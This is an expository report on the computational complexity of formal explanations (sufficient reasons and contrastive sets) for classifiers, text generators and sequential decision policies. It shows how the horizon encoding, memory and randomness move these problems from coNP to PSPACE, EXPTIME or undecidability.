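# The complexity of explaining text generators and sequential decision policies

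## Explanation problems and their difficulty for one-shot classifiers

Formal explainability is a branch of computer science that studies how to explain a machine-learning model's output with provable guarantees. Here, an explanation is a set of input parts (pixels of an image, fields of a loan application, words of a prompt) together with a precise statement of how the output depends on them. The complexity theory of explanations is the study of how much computation is needed to find such a set or check a proposed one, and how that amount varies between kinds of model.

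Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces the field to two research teams that independently sought an alternative to informal tools. The best known of these, LIME and SHAP, score each part of the input by its apparent importance, with no guarantee about the score. Marques-Silva considers this a serious defect when people's interests are at stake, and mentions an explanation that fitted a declined bank loan and an approved one equally well.

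Most of the theory concerns one-shot classifiers, which take one input and return one label. Programs that write text word by word and controllers that steer a robot through many moves are different because each output affects the model's next input. The theory for them builds on the classifier theory and uses its definitions.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Let f be a classifier with n inputs, and let x = (x1, …, xn) be the particular input whose output needs explaining. A *sufficient reason* is a set S of input parts that forces the output: hold the parts in S at their values in x, and f returns the same label whatever values the other parts take. Write x_S for the held values and z for a fill-in, that is, any choice of values for the parts outside S. The condition is then

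f(x_S ; z) = f(x) for every fill-in z.

The set of all n parts always meets this condition but is uninformative, so small sets are more useful. A sufficient reason is *minimal* if it contains no smaller sufficient reason, and *minimum* if no other sufficient reason has fewer parts. Every minimum reason is minimal, but a minimal reason can have many more parts than a minimum one.

A *contrastive set* is a set C of input parts for which at least one choice of new values changes the output when all other parts keep their values in x. Minimal and minimum have the same meanings for contrastive sets, and the size of a minimum contrastive set is the smallest number of parts that must change for the output to change. C is contrastive exactly when the parts outside C do not form a sufficient reason.

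An invented function of three Boolean inputs shows all of this at work:

f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1.

Holding x1 at 1 forces the output to be 1, so {x1} is a sufficient reason. It is minimum because the empty set is not sufficient. Holding x2 and x3 at 1 also forces output 1, but holding only one of them does not, because the output is 0 when the other two features are 0. So {x2, x3} is minimal but not minimum. Changing x1 alone does not flip the output, because x2 AND x3 stays true. Changing x2, x3 or both does not flip it either, because x1 stays true. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

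The sets {x1} and {x2, x3} each share an element with both contrastive sets, and each loses that property if any element is removed. A set with this property is a *minimal hitting set* of the other family. Likewise, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are the minimal hitting sets of {x1} and {x2, x3}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that this relation holds for every classifier and every input. They derived it from Raymond Reiter's work of the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, but there is also a short direct argument. If a set S shares no element with some contrastive set C, then all of C is free to change, so the output can flip and S is not a sufficient reason. If S shares an element with every contrastive set, then the elements outside S contain no contrastive set, so changing them cannot flip the output and S is a sufficient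 reason.

Terminology varies between papers. "Abductive explanation" (AXp) and "prime implicant explanation" are other names for a sufficient reason, usually a minimal one. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "weak" AXp when minimality is not part of the claim. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) write "subset-minimal" for minimal and "cardinally minimal" for minimum, so readers can misread a theorem about "minimal" explanations if they don't check which of the two it concerns.

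### The classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory they require as the input grows. "Polynomial" means bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, and "exponential" means growing like 2 to such a power. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for the whole class. It is *complete* for the class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it.

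| Class | Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Can an algorithm settle it in polynomial time? | Does this network output 1 on this input? |
| NP | Is there a short certificate that passes a quick check? | Does some fill-in for these parts flip the output? |
| coNP | Does every candidate pass a quick check? | Do all fill-ins leave the output as it is? |
| Σ₂ᵖ ("Sigma-2-p"), the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Is there a choice such that every reply to it passes a quick check? | Is there a set of at most k parts such that all fill-ins for the rest leave the output as it is? |
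| #P | How many candidates pass a quick check? | How many fill-ins give output 1? |
| PSPACE | Can an algorithm settle it with polynomial memory, however long it takes? | Can the first player force a win in a board game that ends after polynomially many moves? |
| EXPTIME | Can an algorithm settle it in exponential time? | Can White force a win in chess on an n-by-n board with no limit on the number of moves? |
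| NEXPTIME | Is there an exponentially long certificate that passes an exponentially long check? | Do three colours suffice for a graph with exponentially many nodes, which a small circuit describes? |
| EXPSPACE | Can an algorithm settle it with exponential memory? | Do two text patterns match the same strings, if patterns may contain a "repeat twice" operator? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers correctly in every case. | Does this program ever halt? |

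Each level of the polynomial hierarchy adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". NP and coNP form the first level. An algorithm for a Σ₂ᵖ problem can guess a choice and then use an oracle to answer an NP or coNP question about it in one step. The class #P is not part of the hierarchy because the answers to its problems are numbers rather than yes or no.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP, which nearly every researcher assumes but nobody has proved. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, which contains NP. P is known to differ from EXPTIME, so a problem that is hard for EXPTIME, or for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE, which both contain it, has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

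### Three kinds of model compared

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the folklore claim that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. They proposed measuring interpretability by the computational complexity of answering questions about a model. All their models have Boolean inputs and a Boolean output. The neural networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function). A linear model, or perceptron, has no hidden layers and compares one weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

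| Problem | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking: is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum reason: does a sufficient reason with at most k parts exist? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change: can changing at most k parts flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Counting: how many fill-ins give output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

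The folklore holds for neural networks, which are harder than trees on every problem and harder than linear models on every problem except counting. It implies no ranking between trees and linear models. Finding a minimum reason is harder for trees than for linear models, but counting is easier. Later complexity papers, including *Additive Models Explained* (2025), have kept the same list of problems.

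The entries for neural networks follow from the fact that these networks can simulate any Boolean circuit. If a is 0 or 1, the unit max(0, 1 − a) computes NOT a. For m such inputs, the unit max(0, a1 + … + am − (m − 1)) computes their AND. Any Boolean circuit can be built from these two gates, and translating it into a network takes polynomial time.

Checking whether a set of parts is a sufficient reason is at least as hard as recognising tautologies, the standard coNP-complete problem. To test whether a Boolean formula is a tautology, one can build the network that computes it and run that network on an arbitrary input. If the output is 0, the formula is not a tautology. If the output is 1, the formula is a tautology exactly when the empty set of parts is a sufficient reason for that output. For the smallest change, Barceló and colleagues started from the problem of choosing at most k nodes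 in a graph so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. Their formula has one variable per node and is true when every edge has an endpoint set to 1. Flipping at most k variables of the all-zero input can therefore change the output exactly when k nodes can cover the graph. The minimum-reason proof is more involved and uses a problem about short implicants of formulas that Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. All of these hardness proofs work for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

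Why does the minimum reason land a level higher than the smallest change? Written out, the question is

there is a set S with at most k parts such that, for all fill-ins z, f(x_S ; z) = f(x).

The order of the two quantifiers matters. Naming a set S does not prove that a small reason exists, because one must still check that the output stays the same for every fill-in of the other parts, and for a network that check is itself coNP-complete. In the smallest-change problem, the corresponding statement is "there is an input y that differs from x in at most k places and has f(y) ≠ f(x)". It has only one quantifier, so a given y can be checked by running the network once.

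The same reading accounts for the two simple families. In a decision tree, one can check a set in polynomial time by removing the branches that contradict the held values and seeing whether all the leaves still reachable have the same label. This eliminates the "for all" but not the search over sets, so the problem is in NP. In a linear model, the search disappears as well. One ranks the parts by how strongly their actual values push the weighted sum towards the current output, takes the top k, and checks that set by giving every free part the value that pushes the sum furthest the other way.

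*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) shows that, for ReLU networks, the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness carries over from Boolean inputs to discrete and continuous ones. It also shows that, for every ε > 0, finding a reason whose size is within a factor n^(1/2 − ε) of the minimum is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, where n is the number of input parts. With 10,000 input parts and a small ε, that factor is just under 100.

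Explaining more restricted networks can also reach this level of difficulty. A neural additive model is a sum of small networks, each of which reads a single input part in the classic form. Finding a minimum sufficient reason for a classic model takes only linearly many calls to a network verifier, a program that decides whether any input in a given region produces a given output. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard when the small networks can read even a constant number of parts together.

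All of these are worst-case results over families of models, with the model as part of the input. An algorithm for the checking problem receives the network's weights along with x and S, and coNP-completeness means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves the problem for every network in the family. The family includes networks constructed to encode hard formulas as well as networks trained on data, so the theorem does not establish how hard the problem is for a particular trained network.

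### Finding a minimal reason by deletion

If a minimum reason is out of reach, a minimal one may still be affordable. The standard method is greedy deletion, which Marques-Silva presents as the common core of algorithms for many kinds of model:

1. Start with the set W of all n input parts.
2. Take the parts one after another. For each part i, check whether W without i is still a sufficient reason.
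3. If it is, remove i from W for good. If it is not, keep i.
4. When every part has had its turn, return W.

This takes n checks, one per input part. In the example, suppose the procedure tries to remove the parts in the order x1, x2, x3. The set {x2, x3} is sufficient, so it removes x1. Neither {x3} nor {x2} is sufficient, so it keeps both parts and returns {x2, x3}. In the order x3, x2, x1, the sets {x1, x2} and {x1} are sufficient but the empty set is not, so it returns {x1}. Both runs take three checks and return a minimal set, but only {x1} is minimum, and the procedure has no step that identifies which result is minimum.

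The gap can be as large as the number of inputs allows. In a larger version of the example, x1 OR (x2 AND … AND xn) with all inputs at 1, removing x1 first leaves a reason with n − 1 parts, although x1 alone would be enough.

One pass is enough because sufficiency is *monotone*, meaning that adding parts to a sufficient reason always leaves it sufficient. The procedure keeps a part only if removing it made a larger version of W insufficient. Removing that part from the final, smaller W must then also leave an insufficient set, so no part needs a second check. Without monotonicity, one would have to test every subset of W. Monotonicity can fail when one relaxes the definition to require only that the output stay the same with high probability. Bassan and colleagues, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite an earlier result that under this relaxed definition even a minimal reason is NP-hard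 to find for decision trees, whereas under the strict definition it takes polynomial time.

A minimal reason is easier to find than a minimum one because deletion makes one final decision about each part and never compares alternative sets. For a neural network, each decision requires answering a coNP question, which is hard, but n parts require only n decisions. Finding a minimum reason requires determining whether any smaller set would suffice, and 1,000 parts have about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of size ten. For neural networks this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even with calls to an NP-type verifier, under the usual assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The same gap appears one level lower for decision trees, where deletion takes polynomial time and finding a minimum reason is NP-complete.

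Hitting-set duality gives another way to find a minimum sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is a set that hits every contrastive set, so a smallest such set is a minimum sufficient reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends this approach as often more efficient than a direct search, with an optimisation solver for the hitting-set step, which is NP-hard. For a decision tree, this step is the only computationally hard one, because *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for listing all the tree's minimal contrastive sets at a given input.

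Minimal contrastive sets are also easier to extract. Ignatiev and colleagues note that finding one takes only logarithmically many solver calls, while every algorithm they knew for finding a minimal sufficient reason needed linearly many in the worst case. They also measured how many calls it takes to list every minimal explanation of both kinds for one input, using ensembles of small decision trees (50 trees per class, each of depth 3) for six standard datasets. The average was about 16 calls on a dataset of consumer loans and about 748 on a dataset of German credit applicants. In the German data, an average prediction had 59 different minimal sufficient reasons and 67 minimal contrastive sets. A single minimal reason may therefore be one of dozens that meet the definition equally well.

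Those measurements date from 2020 and concern tree ensembles with few inputs. In 2025, Bassan, Eliav and Gur still described most methods for finding small sufficient reasons for neural networks' predictions as either unable to scale or prone to returning needlessly large sets.

### Systems that answer more than once

Text generators and sequential decision policies produce a sequence of outputs, whereas a classifier produces one. The simplest way to extend results about classifiers to either kind of system is unrolling, which means writing several successive uses of a network as one larger network.

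An *autoregressive generator* is a model that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced.

*Greedy decoding* is generation that always takes the most probable next token. It leaves nothing to chance, so the prompt determines the output.

A *policy* is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps the current state of the environment, or the observations so far, to an action. For example, the controller that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands is a policy.

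A *run* is the sequence of states a policy visits and actions it takes in its environment. Each action affects the next state, so one early action can change the rest of the run.

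## Stating the problem: horizon, memory, randomness and input size

Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets are defined the same way for a generator or a policy as for a classifier, except that f stands for a whole run instead of a single answer. How hard they are to find depends on details that a one-shot classifier lacks, such as the length of the run, the amount of past text the system can still read, and any random events during the run. Different choices for these details can make seemingly the same question anything from coNP-complete to undecidable.

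### Generators and policies as step-by-step machines

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, define an *autoregressive machine*, an abstract model that covers text generators and ordinary computer programs alike. It has a finite vocabulary, a next-token function π that maps any string of tokens to a single token, and two separate sets of tokens that mean "accept" and "reject". One step appends a token:

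f_π(x) = (x, π(x)).

The machine repeats this step until it produces an accepting or rejecting token. T steps turn a prompt x of n tokens into a string of n + T tokens. A user may want an explanation of all T new tokens or only of the last one. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) makes the same distinction, but to count the training examples a learner needs. Here f maps the prompt to whichever output the user wants explained, and the input parts are the prompt tokens.

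An invented generator has only two tokens, 0 and 1. It reads the last three tokens and outputs 1 exactly when the two oldest differ. On the prompt 1, 0, 0 it writes 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and then repeats that sequence. The first new token depends only on the first two prompt tokens, so those two are a minimum sufficient reason for it. The third new token is 1 exactly when the prompt contains an odd number of 1s, so its only sufficient reason is the whole prompt, even though the rule uses only two tokens at each step.

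Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe policies with a similar loop that includes an environment, where the current state and the action determine which states can come next. A *memoryless* policy uses only the current observation, while a *memoryful* one also keeps a hidden state that it updates at every step, so earlier observations can affect its actions.

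### What the instance has to specify

Complexity classes measure running time against the length of the instance, so a problem's complexity can depend on how the horizon T is written. *Unary* notation uses T symbols and binary uses about log₂ T, so a horizon of one million takes a million symbols in unary and 20 in binary. An algorithm that simulates every step therefore runs in polynomial time when the horizon is written in unary, but in exponential time when it is written in binary.

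Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that the encoding has this effect for transformers, the network architecture behind current language models. Deciding whether a transformer that classifies strings accepts at least one string of at most n tokens is NP-complete when n is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when n is written in binary.

The same thing happens in planning. A Markov decision process is an environment with random transitions and numerical rewards, and a basic question is whether a given action is an optimal first move when H steps remain. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is P-complete if H is at most polynomial in the size of the process. The case where H is written in binary stayed open until Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues proved it EXPTIME-complete in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018).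 They describe a binary horizon as a compact way to write an exponentially deep copy of the process, with one layer per step. Their problem is to find the best policy, whereas explanation problems start from an existing one. Balaji and colleagues note that polynomial space is enough to evaluate a fixed policy over H steps, as long as the policy and the process it induces have short descriptions.

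The encoding of the environment also affects complexity. If the instance lists every state, a deterministic environment under a memoryless policy must revisit a state within that number of steps and then repeats its behaviour, which makes any horizon easy to compute. If a state consists of n bits, there are 2ⁿ states, and the first repeat may take exponentially many steps.

The instance must also specify the memory. With a *fixed window* of w tokens, π depends only on the last w tokens. With a *growing context*, it can depend on everything since the start of the prompt. Some systems also carry hidden information from step to step, which can matter even for short outputs. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) cites Wu's observation that a generator that retains only its text cannot write a random number followed by its prime factors, unless factoring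 is easy. A generator with hidden memory can do this easily by picking the primes first, writing their product and then writing the primes.

Decoding and the environment may each be deterministic, nondeterministic or random. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, count sampling with a fixed random seed as deterministic, like greedy decoding. If decoding is truly random, checking an explanation becomes a question about probabilities, which is a counting problem. A nondeterministic environment has a set of possible next states with no probabilities attached, and a guarantee must hold for all of them. Even the full input may not determine which run occurs, so a particular run may have no sufficient reason. One can then explain a property that all possible runs share, or treat the environment's choices as extra parts of the input.

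Greedy decoding also differs from finding the most probable complete text, which *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) treats as a separate problem. The number of complete texts grows exponentially with their length, so a fast next-token function does not by itself give a fast way to find the most probable one.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* makes the model part of the input, as Barceló and colleagues did for classifiers. It requires the model to have a description of polynomial size from which one can compute next-token probabilities in polynomial time. If the model and the maximum prompt length are both constants, only finitely many instances exist, and a large enough lookup table can answer them all.

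### Unrolling a run into one circuit

If the generator is deterministic, π runs in polynomial time, and T is written in unary, then checking a sufficient reason is no harder, in terms of complexity classes, than for a neural classifier. The derivation is new to this report, but each step is standard.

1. For a context of m tokens, turn the computation of π into a Boolean circuit. Cui and colleagues cite a theorem by Savage (1972) that a computation of t steps has a circuit of size proportional to at most t². Since π takes polynomial time, the circuit has polynomial size.
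2. Build such a circuit for each context length from n to n + T − 1 and chain them together. The first circuit reads the prompt, the second reads the prompt and the first new token, and so on. If p(m) bounds the size of one circuit and grows with m, the chain has size at most T · p(n + T).
3. T takes up T symbols of the instance, so this size is polynomial in the length of the instance. The whole run is now a single function of the prompt, and a circuit of polynomial size computes it.
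4. Fix the tokens in S, leave the others free, and compare the circuit's output with the actual output. A fill-in that changes the output is a short certificate that S is not a sufficient reason, because one can run the generator for T steps and see the difference. Checking is therefore in coNP.
5. The minimum problem puts "there is a set S of at most k tokens" in front of the same check, so it belongs to Σ₂ᵖ.

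When T = 1, a generator produces a single token and is therefore a classifier, so the problems are already coNP-hard and Σ₂ᵖ-hard if the family of generators includes every multilayer perceptron. The same holds for any larger fixed horizon, because a generator can output the classifier's label first and then filler tokens. A transformer can also simulate a multilayer perceptron in one step if its internal vectors are wide enough, since one attention layer can collect the n prompt bits into a single vector and pass it to the feed-forward network.

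Together, these bounds imply that checking is coNP-complete and the minimum problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as for a one-shot network. The smallest-change problem stays NP-complete by the same reasoning. Greedy deletion still takes n checks to find a minimal reason, since the prompt has n tokens however long the output is.

Each check does become larger with the horizon. Unrolling a network with 1,000 ReLU units over 100 tokens gives 100,000 units, because the copies share their weights but not their internal values. A verifier that splits cases on whether each unit is active may have to consider 2^100,000 combinations, compared with 2^1,000 for a single step. Hosseini and colleagues found the same linear growth in size for policies. The constraints describing the states reachable at step t have at most t + 1 times as many variables as those for a single step, but the solver's search can still take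 time exponential in the number of variables.

These classes stay the same when the environment is nondeterministic. A counterexample then consists of a fill-in and a list of the environment's T choices, and one can still check it in polynomial time by replaying the run.

The complexity class can rise with the horizon when a single step is easy to explain. For a linear model, checking a reason and the minimum problem are both in P. But according to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one neuron that repeatedly reads its own output can simulate any circuit of size s with n inputs. It needs dimension of order ns + s² and order s² steps, regardless of the circuit's depth. If the circuit's input bits appear in the prompt as separate tokens, checking a reason for the neuron's last token is therefore coNP-hard. This problem is also in coNP,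 because the unrolling argument applies to this generator too.

Explanation can be hard even for a single fixed model, a case the classifier theory does not cover. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that one transformer of constant size can run any program described in its prompt, if its window is long enough. Suppose the prompt contains a description of a Boolean circuit followed by an input for it, and the program evaluates the circuit on that input. If the description is fixed and the input can vary, deciding whether the description is a sufficient reason for the final token means deciding whether the circuit's output is constant, which is coNP-hard.

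### A binary horizon with a fixed window

Now suppose T is written in binary and the generator has a fixed window of w tokens, where w is at most polynomial in the size of the instance. Unrolling no longer helps, because the circuit could contain exponentially many copies of the network. But to predict token number T, a program needs to keep only the last w tokens and a counter in memory, and it can overwrite both at every step.

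Checking also fits in polynomial space. The program tries the fill-ins one at a time. For each one, it runs the generator on the actual and altered prompts side by side and compares tokens as they appear, because storing the actual output first could take exponential memory. For the minimum problem, it also tries every set S. This is very slow, but PSPACE puts no limit on time.

The matching lower bound comes from a simulation by Li and Wang that uses a *Post machine*, a simple program whose only storage is a queue. The machine removes a symbol from the front, changes its internal state, and adds a symbol at the back. Post machines can compute whatever Turing machines can, because the queue can hold the tape in a loop. Moving right on the tape takes one queue operation, and moving left takes a rotation of the queue.

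A transformer with a fixed window behaves like such a queue because at each step the oldest token drops out and a new one comes in. In the construction, each token encodes a tape symbol and a machine state. A single attention head retrieves the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and the feed-forward network looks up the machine's rule for that pair to produce the next token. One layer is enough. To simulate a machine that uses s tape cells for t steps, the construction uses a window of order s and generates on the order of t · s tokens.

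A machine with polynomially many tape cells can run for exponentially many steps before it halts or repeats a configuration. That number of steps can be written in polynomially many binary digits, so an instance can specify it as the horizon T. If a generator simulates the machine and keeps outputting its result after it halts, then checking whether token T is "accept" can decide any problem in PSPACE. Predicting the last token is therefore PSPACE-hard, even without explaining it.

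One more step, also new in this report, proves hardness for explanations. The machine's input is built into the generator, and the prompt is a single switch token. If the switch is 0, the generator writes "reject" forever. If it is 1, the generator simulates the machine and writes "reject" at the horizon unless the machine has accepted. The actual prompt is 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for the last token exactly when the machine does not accept, so checking a sufficient reason is PSPACE-hard. Finding a minimum one is also PSPACE-hard, because a reason of size zero exists exactly when the empty set is sufficient. Both problems are PSPACE-complete for these generators, whereas for a classifier they lie on different levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

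If the window is constant, so is the number of possible contexts, and a finite table could in theory describe the generator completely. The table would be far too large to use, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 allow 50,000^1,000 contexts, or about 10^4699. A greedy generator must repeat a context within that many steps and then loop, as the three-token example did after seven. Written in binary, 10^4699 takes about 15,600 digits, roughly as many as it takes to store the 1,000 tokens. A short instance can therefore specify a horizon that covers the generator's entire future.

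### A growing context and an unlimited horizon

If the generator can read everything it has written and the horizon T is written in binary, the context can become exponentially long. Simulating T steps directly takes exponential time, since each step takes time polynomial in the length of the context, which is at most exponential. Trying all fill-ins and all sets S only multiplies this by further exponential factors, so predicting the last token, checking a reason and finding a minimum reason are all in EXPTIME.

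They are also EXPTIME-hard for general polynomial-time next-token functions. Yang and colleagues prove that an autoregressive machine can represent any Turing machine with one token per step. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved, and π can compute the current tape from this log. A machine that runs for 2ⁿ steps then becomes a generator with horizon 2ⁿ, and the switch construction turns predictions into explanations as before.

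When the environment is nondeterministic and the context grows, a counterexample may include an exponentially long list of environment choices. The upper bound for checking then becomes coNEXPTIME, which contains the problems in NEXPTIME with their yes and no answers swapped. With a fixed window, nondeterminism does not change the complexity class, because deterministic and nondeterministic machines with polynomial space can solve the same problems.

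If the horizon is unlimited and the context can grow, the problem is undecidable. The proof reuses the switch, with the target being whether the text ever contains "accept". The empty set is then a sufficient reason exactly when the simulated machine never accepts, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. With a fixed window over a finite vocabulary, the run must eventually loop, so an unlimited horizon is no harder than a very large one written in binary, and the problem stays in PSPACE. This argument requires finitely many contexts, so it does not cover real-valued states.

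### How far the derivations hold for real transformers

The assumption behind unrolling is safe. Sälzer and colleagues point out that each attention head does work quadratic in the length of the text, so the total work is polynomial. Yang and colleagues make an exception only for functions such as the exponential when computed to infinite precision, which no real computer does. The coNP and Σ₂ᵖ upper bounds therefore apply to any real transformer with greedy decoding and a horizon written in unary.

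The PSPACE-hardness proof relies on stronger idealisations. Li and Wang use *hardmax* attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token, whereas real models use softmax, which spreads the weight over many tokens. They leave out layer normalisation, although they say that their results extend to it, and they choose a positional encoding that marks the oldest token in the window. Their simulation also takes up to s tokens per machine step. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), which studies transformers that run their layers several times per token, reduces this to the order of s^(1/k) tokens per step, for any fixed whole number k, by using more heads or layers. With a million cells and k = 2, that is about a thousand tokens per step instead of a million, up to a constant factor. The faster simulation does not change the PSPACE-hardness result.

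Cui and colleagues object more broadly that many proofs about the power of transformers use a different model for each input length, with a longer window or more precise numbers, and so do not show that any one deployed system is Turing-complete. The objection is weaker for explanation problems, where the model is part of the instance and may grow with it. But it matters when deciding which class describes a particular product, which depends largely on what happens when the window is full.

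If generation stops when the context window is full, the output cannot be longer than the window. The horizon is then effectively given in unary, because the model has to hold every token of the run at once. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction, finding that with a context of polynomial length, a generator that only appends text can solve only problems in P, while one that can also erase intermediate work can solve every problem in PSPACE.

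Other systems keep generating text. Cui and colleagues analyse one that stores its text as a queue, reads a fixed number of tokens from the front and adds its output at the back. A window of two tokens is enough to make it exactly as powerful as a computer with memory proportional to the length of the prompt. Some PSPACE-complete problems need only that much memory, so predicting the output of a single fixed system of this kind can be PSPACE-hard. A system that replaces old text with a summary of bounded length is much weaker because its memory is constant. It cannot even recognise palindromes of arbitrary length. A system that can run Python programs with unlimited memory is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does.

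As with classifiers, the hardness proofs do not show whether training produces networks like the ones they construct. There is some small-scale evidence that it can. Yang and colleagues trained a transformer of about 10 million parameters to solve quantified Boolean formulas, a standard PSPACE-complete problem, and to erase finished work along the way. It answered all 100 test formulas with ten variables correctly. Erasing reduced the longest text it had to hold from 151,661 tokens to 649. Formulas with ten variables are tiny, and the training data spelled out the algorithm step by step, so the experiment does not show that ordinary language models contain such computations.

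### From choices to classes

The table assumes a deterministic system, a finite vocabulary, a polynomial-time next-token function and a model that is part of the input. It also assumes that the family of models is rich enough for the hardness proofs and that a fixed window has at most polynomial length. For an unlimited horizon, "predicting" means deciding whether a given token ever appears.

| Horizon | Memory | Predicting the output | Checking a sufficient reason | Minimum reason |
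|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Prompt only | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| T in unary | Fixed window or growing context | P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| T in binary | Fixed window | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| T in binary | Growing context | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Unlimited | Fixed window | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
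| Unlimited | Growing context | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The most common mistake in stating such results is to quote a complexity class without saying how the horizon is encoded. For example, the claim that checking an explanation of T generated tokens is coNP-complete is true if T is written in unary, but false if T is written in binary and the window is fixed, unless coNP equals PSPACE. The phrase "bounded horizon" is ambiguous because the bound can be written in either encoding. When the unary result is applied to a text of 10,000 tokens, its polynomial is in the size of an instance at least 10,000 symbols long.

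## Choosing what to explain in generated text

A classifier outputs only a label to explain, but the user of a text generator must choose whether to explain one word, the exact wording of the text, the answer it contains, or the range of texts the model could have written from the same prompt. Each choice puts a different function f into the definition of a sufficient reason, so the sufficient reasons change too.

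Let x be the prompt and F(x) the text y1, …, yT that greedy decoding produces from it. As before, S is a set of prompt tokens and z is a replacement for the other prompt tokens. D(x) is the distribution over complete texts when the model samples, and g is any function of a text, such as its final answer.

| Explanation target | S is a sufficient reason if, for every fill-in z | Question it answers |
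|---|---|---|
| Next token yt, with the earlier output fixed | π(x_S ; z, y1, …, yt−1) = yt | Given what the model had already written, which parts of the prompt forced this token? |
| Exact text | F(x_S ; z) = F(x) | Which parts forced this wording? |
| Property g of the text | g(F(x_S ; z)) = g(F(x)) | Which parts forced this answer, or this refusal? |
| Distribution over texts | D(x_S ; z) = D(x) | Which parts determine how likely each possible text is? |

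Explanations can also target a property of the output in models that don't generate text. *FAME* (2026) presents a method for neural networks in general and defines a sufficient reason as a set of input parts that guarantees some property P of the output.

### A three-bit generator

An invented generator is small enough to work through by hand. Its prompt consists of three bits a, b and c, which are all 1 here, and it writes two tokens:

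1. The first token copies a.
2. The second token is "yes" if the first token is 1 and b is 1, or if the first token is 0 and c is 1. Otherwise it is "no".

On this prompt the text is "1 yes".

| Target | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| The first token is 1 | {a} |
| The second token is "yes", with the first token fixed at 1 | {b} |
| The exact text is "1 yes" | {a, b} |
| The text ends in "yes" | {a, b} and {b, c} |

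Explaining the exact text requires a, because the first token copies it, and b, because changing b would make the text "1 no". If only the ending matters, {b, c} also works. The first token can then change, but the ending stays "yes" because b produces it when a is 1 and c produces it when a is 0.

The contrastive sets also differ between the exact text and its ending. Changing a alone gives "0 yes", so {a} is a contrastive set for the exact text. But the ending flips only if b changes or if a and c change together.

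{b} is a reason only if the first token is fixed. If b stays at 1 and a and c are set to 0, rerunning the generator produces "0 no".

### Explaining one token

Explaining a single token is useful when the fault is in one place, such as a wrong digit in a date. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) looks for the smallest part of the context from which a model still predicts the same token. One example uses a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. The language model GPT-2 needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

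Vafa and colleagues test a candidate set of context tokens by deleting all the others, so checking each candidate takes a single run of the model. A strict sufficient reason must preserve the prediction whatever tokens replace the others, which makes the check coNP-complete. Finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard under the strict definition and, as Vafa and colleagues note, NP-hard under theirs. They approximate the smallest set by starting with no tokens and repeatedly adding the context token that most raises the probability of the target, until the model predicts it. Each output token needs a separate search.

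A later token's context includes tokens the model generated, so we have to decide whether to count them as parts of the input. If the first output token of the three-bit generator counts, the minimal reasons for "yes" are {first token, b} and {b, c}. The set {first token, b} is a correct reason, but it leaves out bit a, which determined the first token.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, calls the resulting misreading the *self-attribution fallacy*. Suppose a model's summary contains an invented fact. A tool that scores every token in the context gives most of the weight to the preceding words of the summary, and the user concludes that the source document played no part in the invention. But the scores only measure how much each token helped to predict the next one. To find out which part of the source led to the invention, one has to hold the summary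 up to that point fixed and score only the source.

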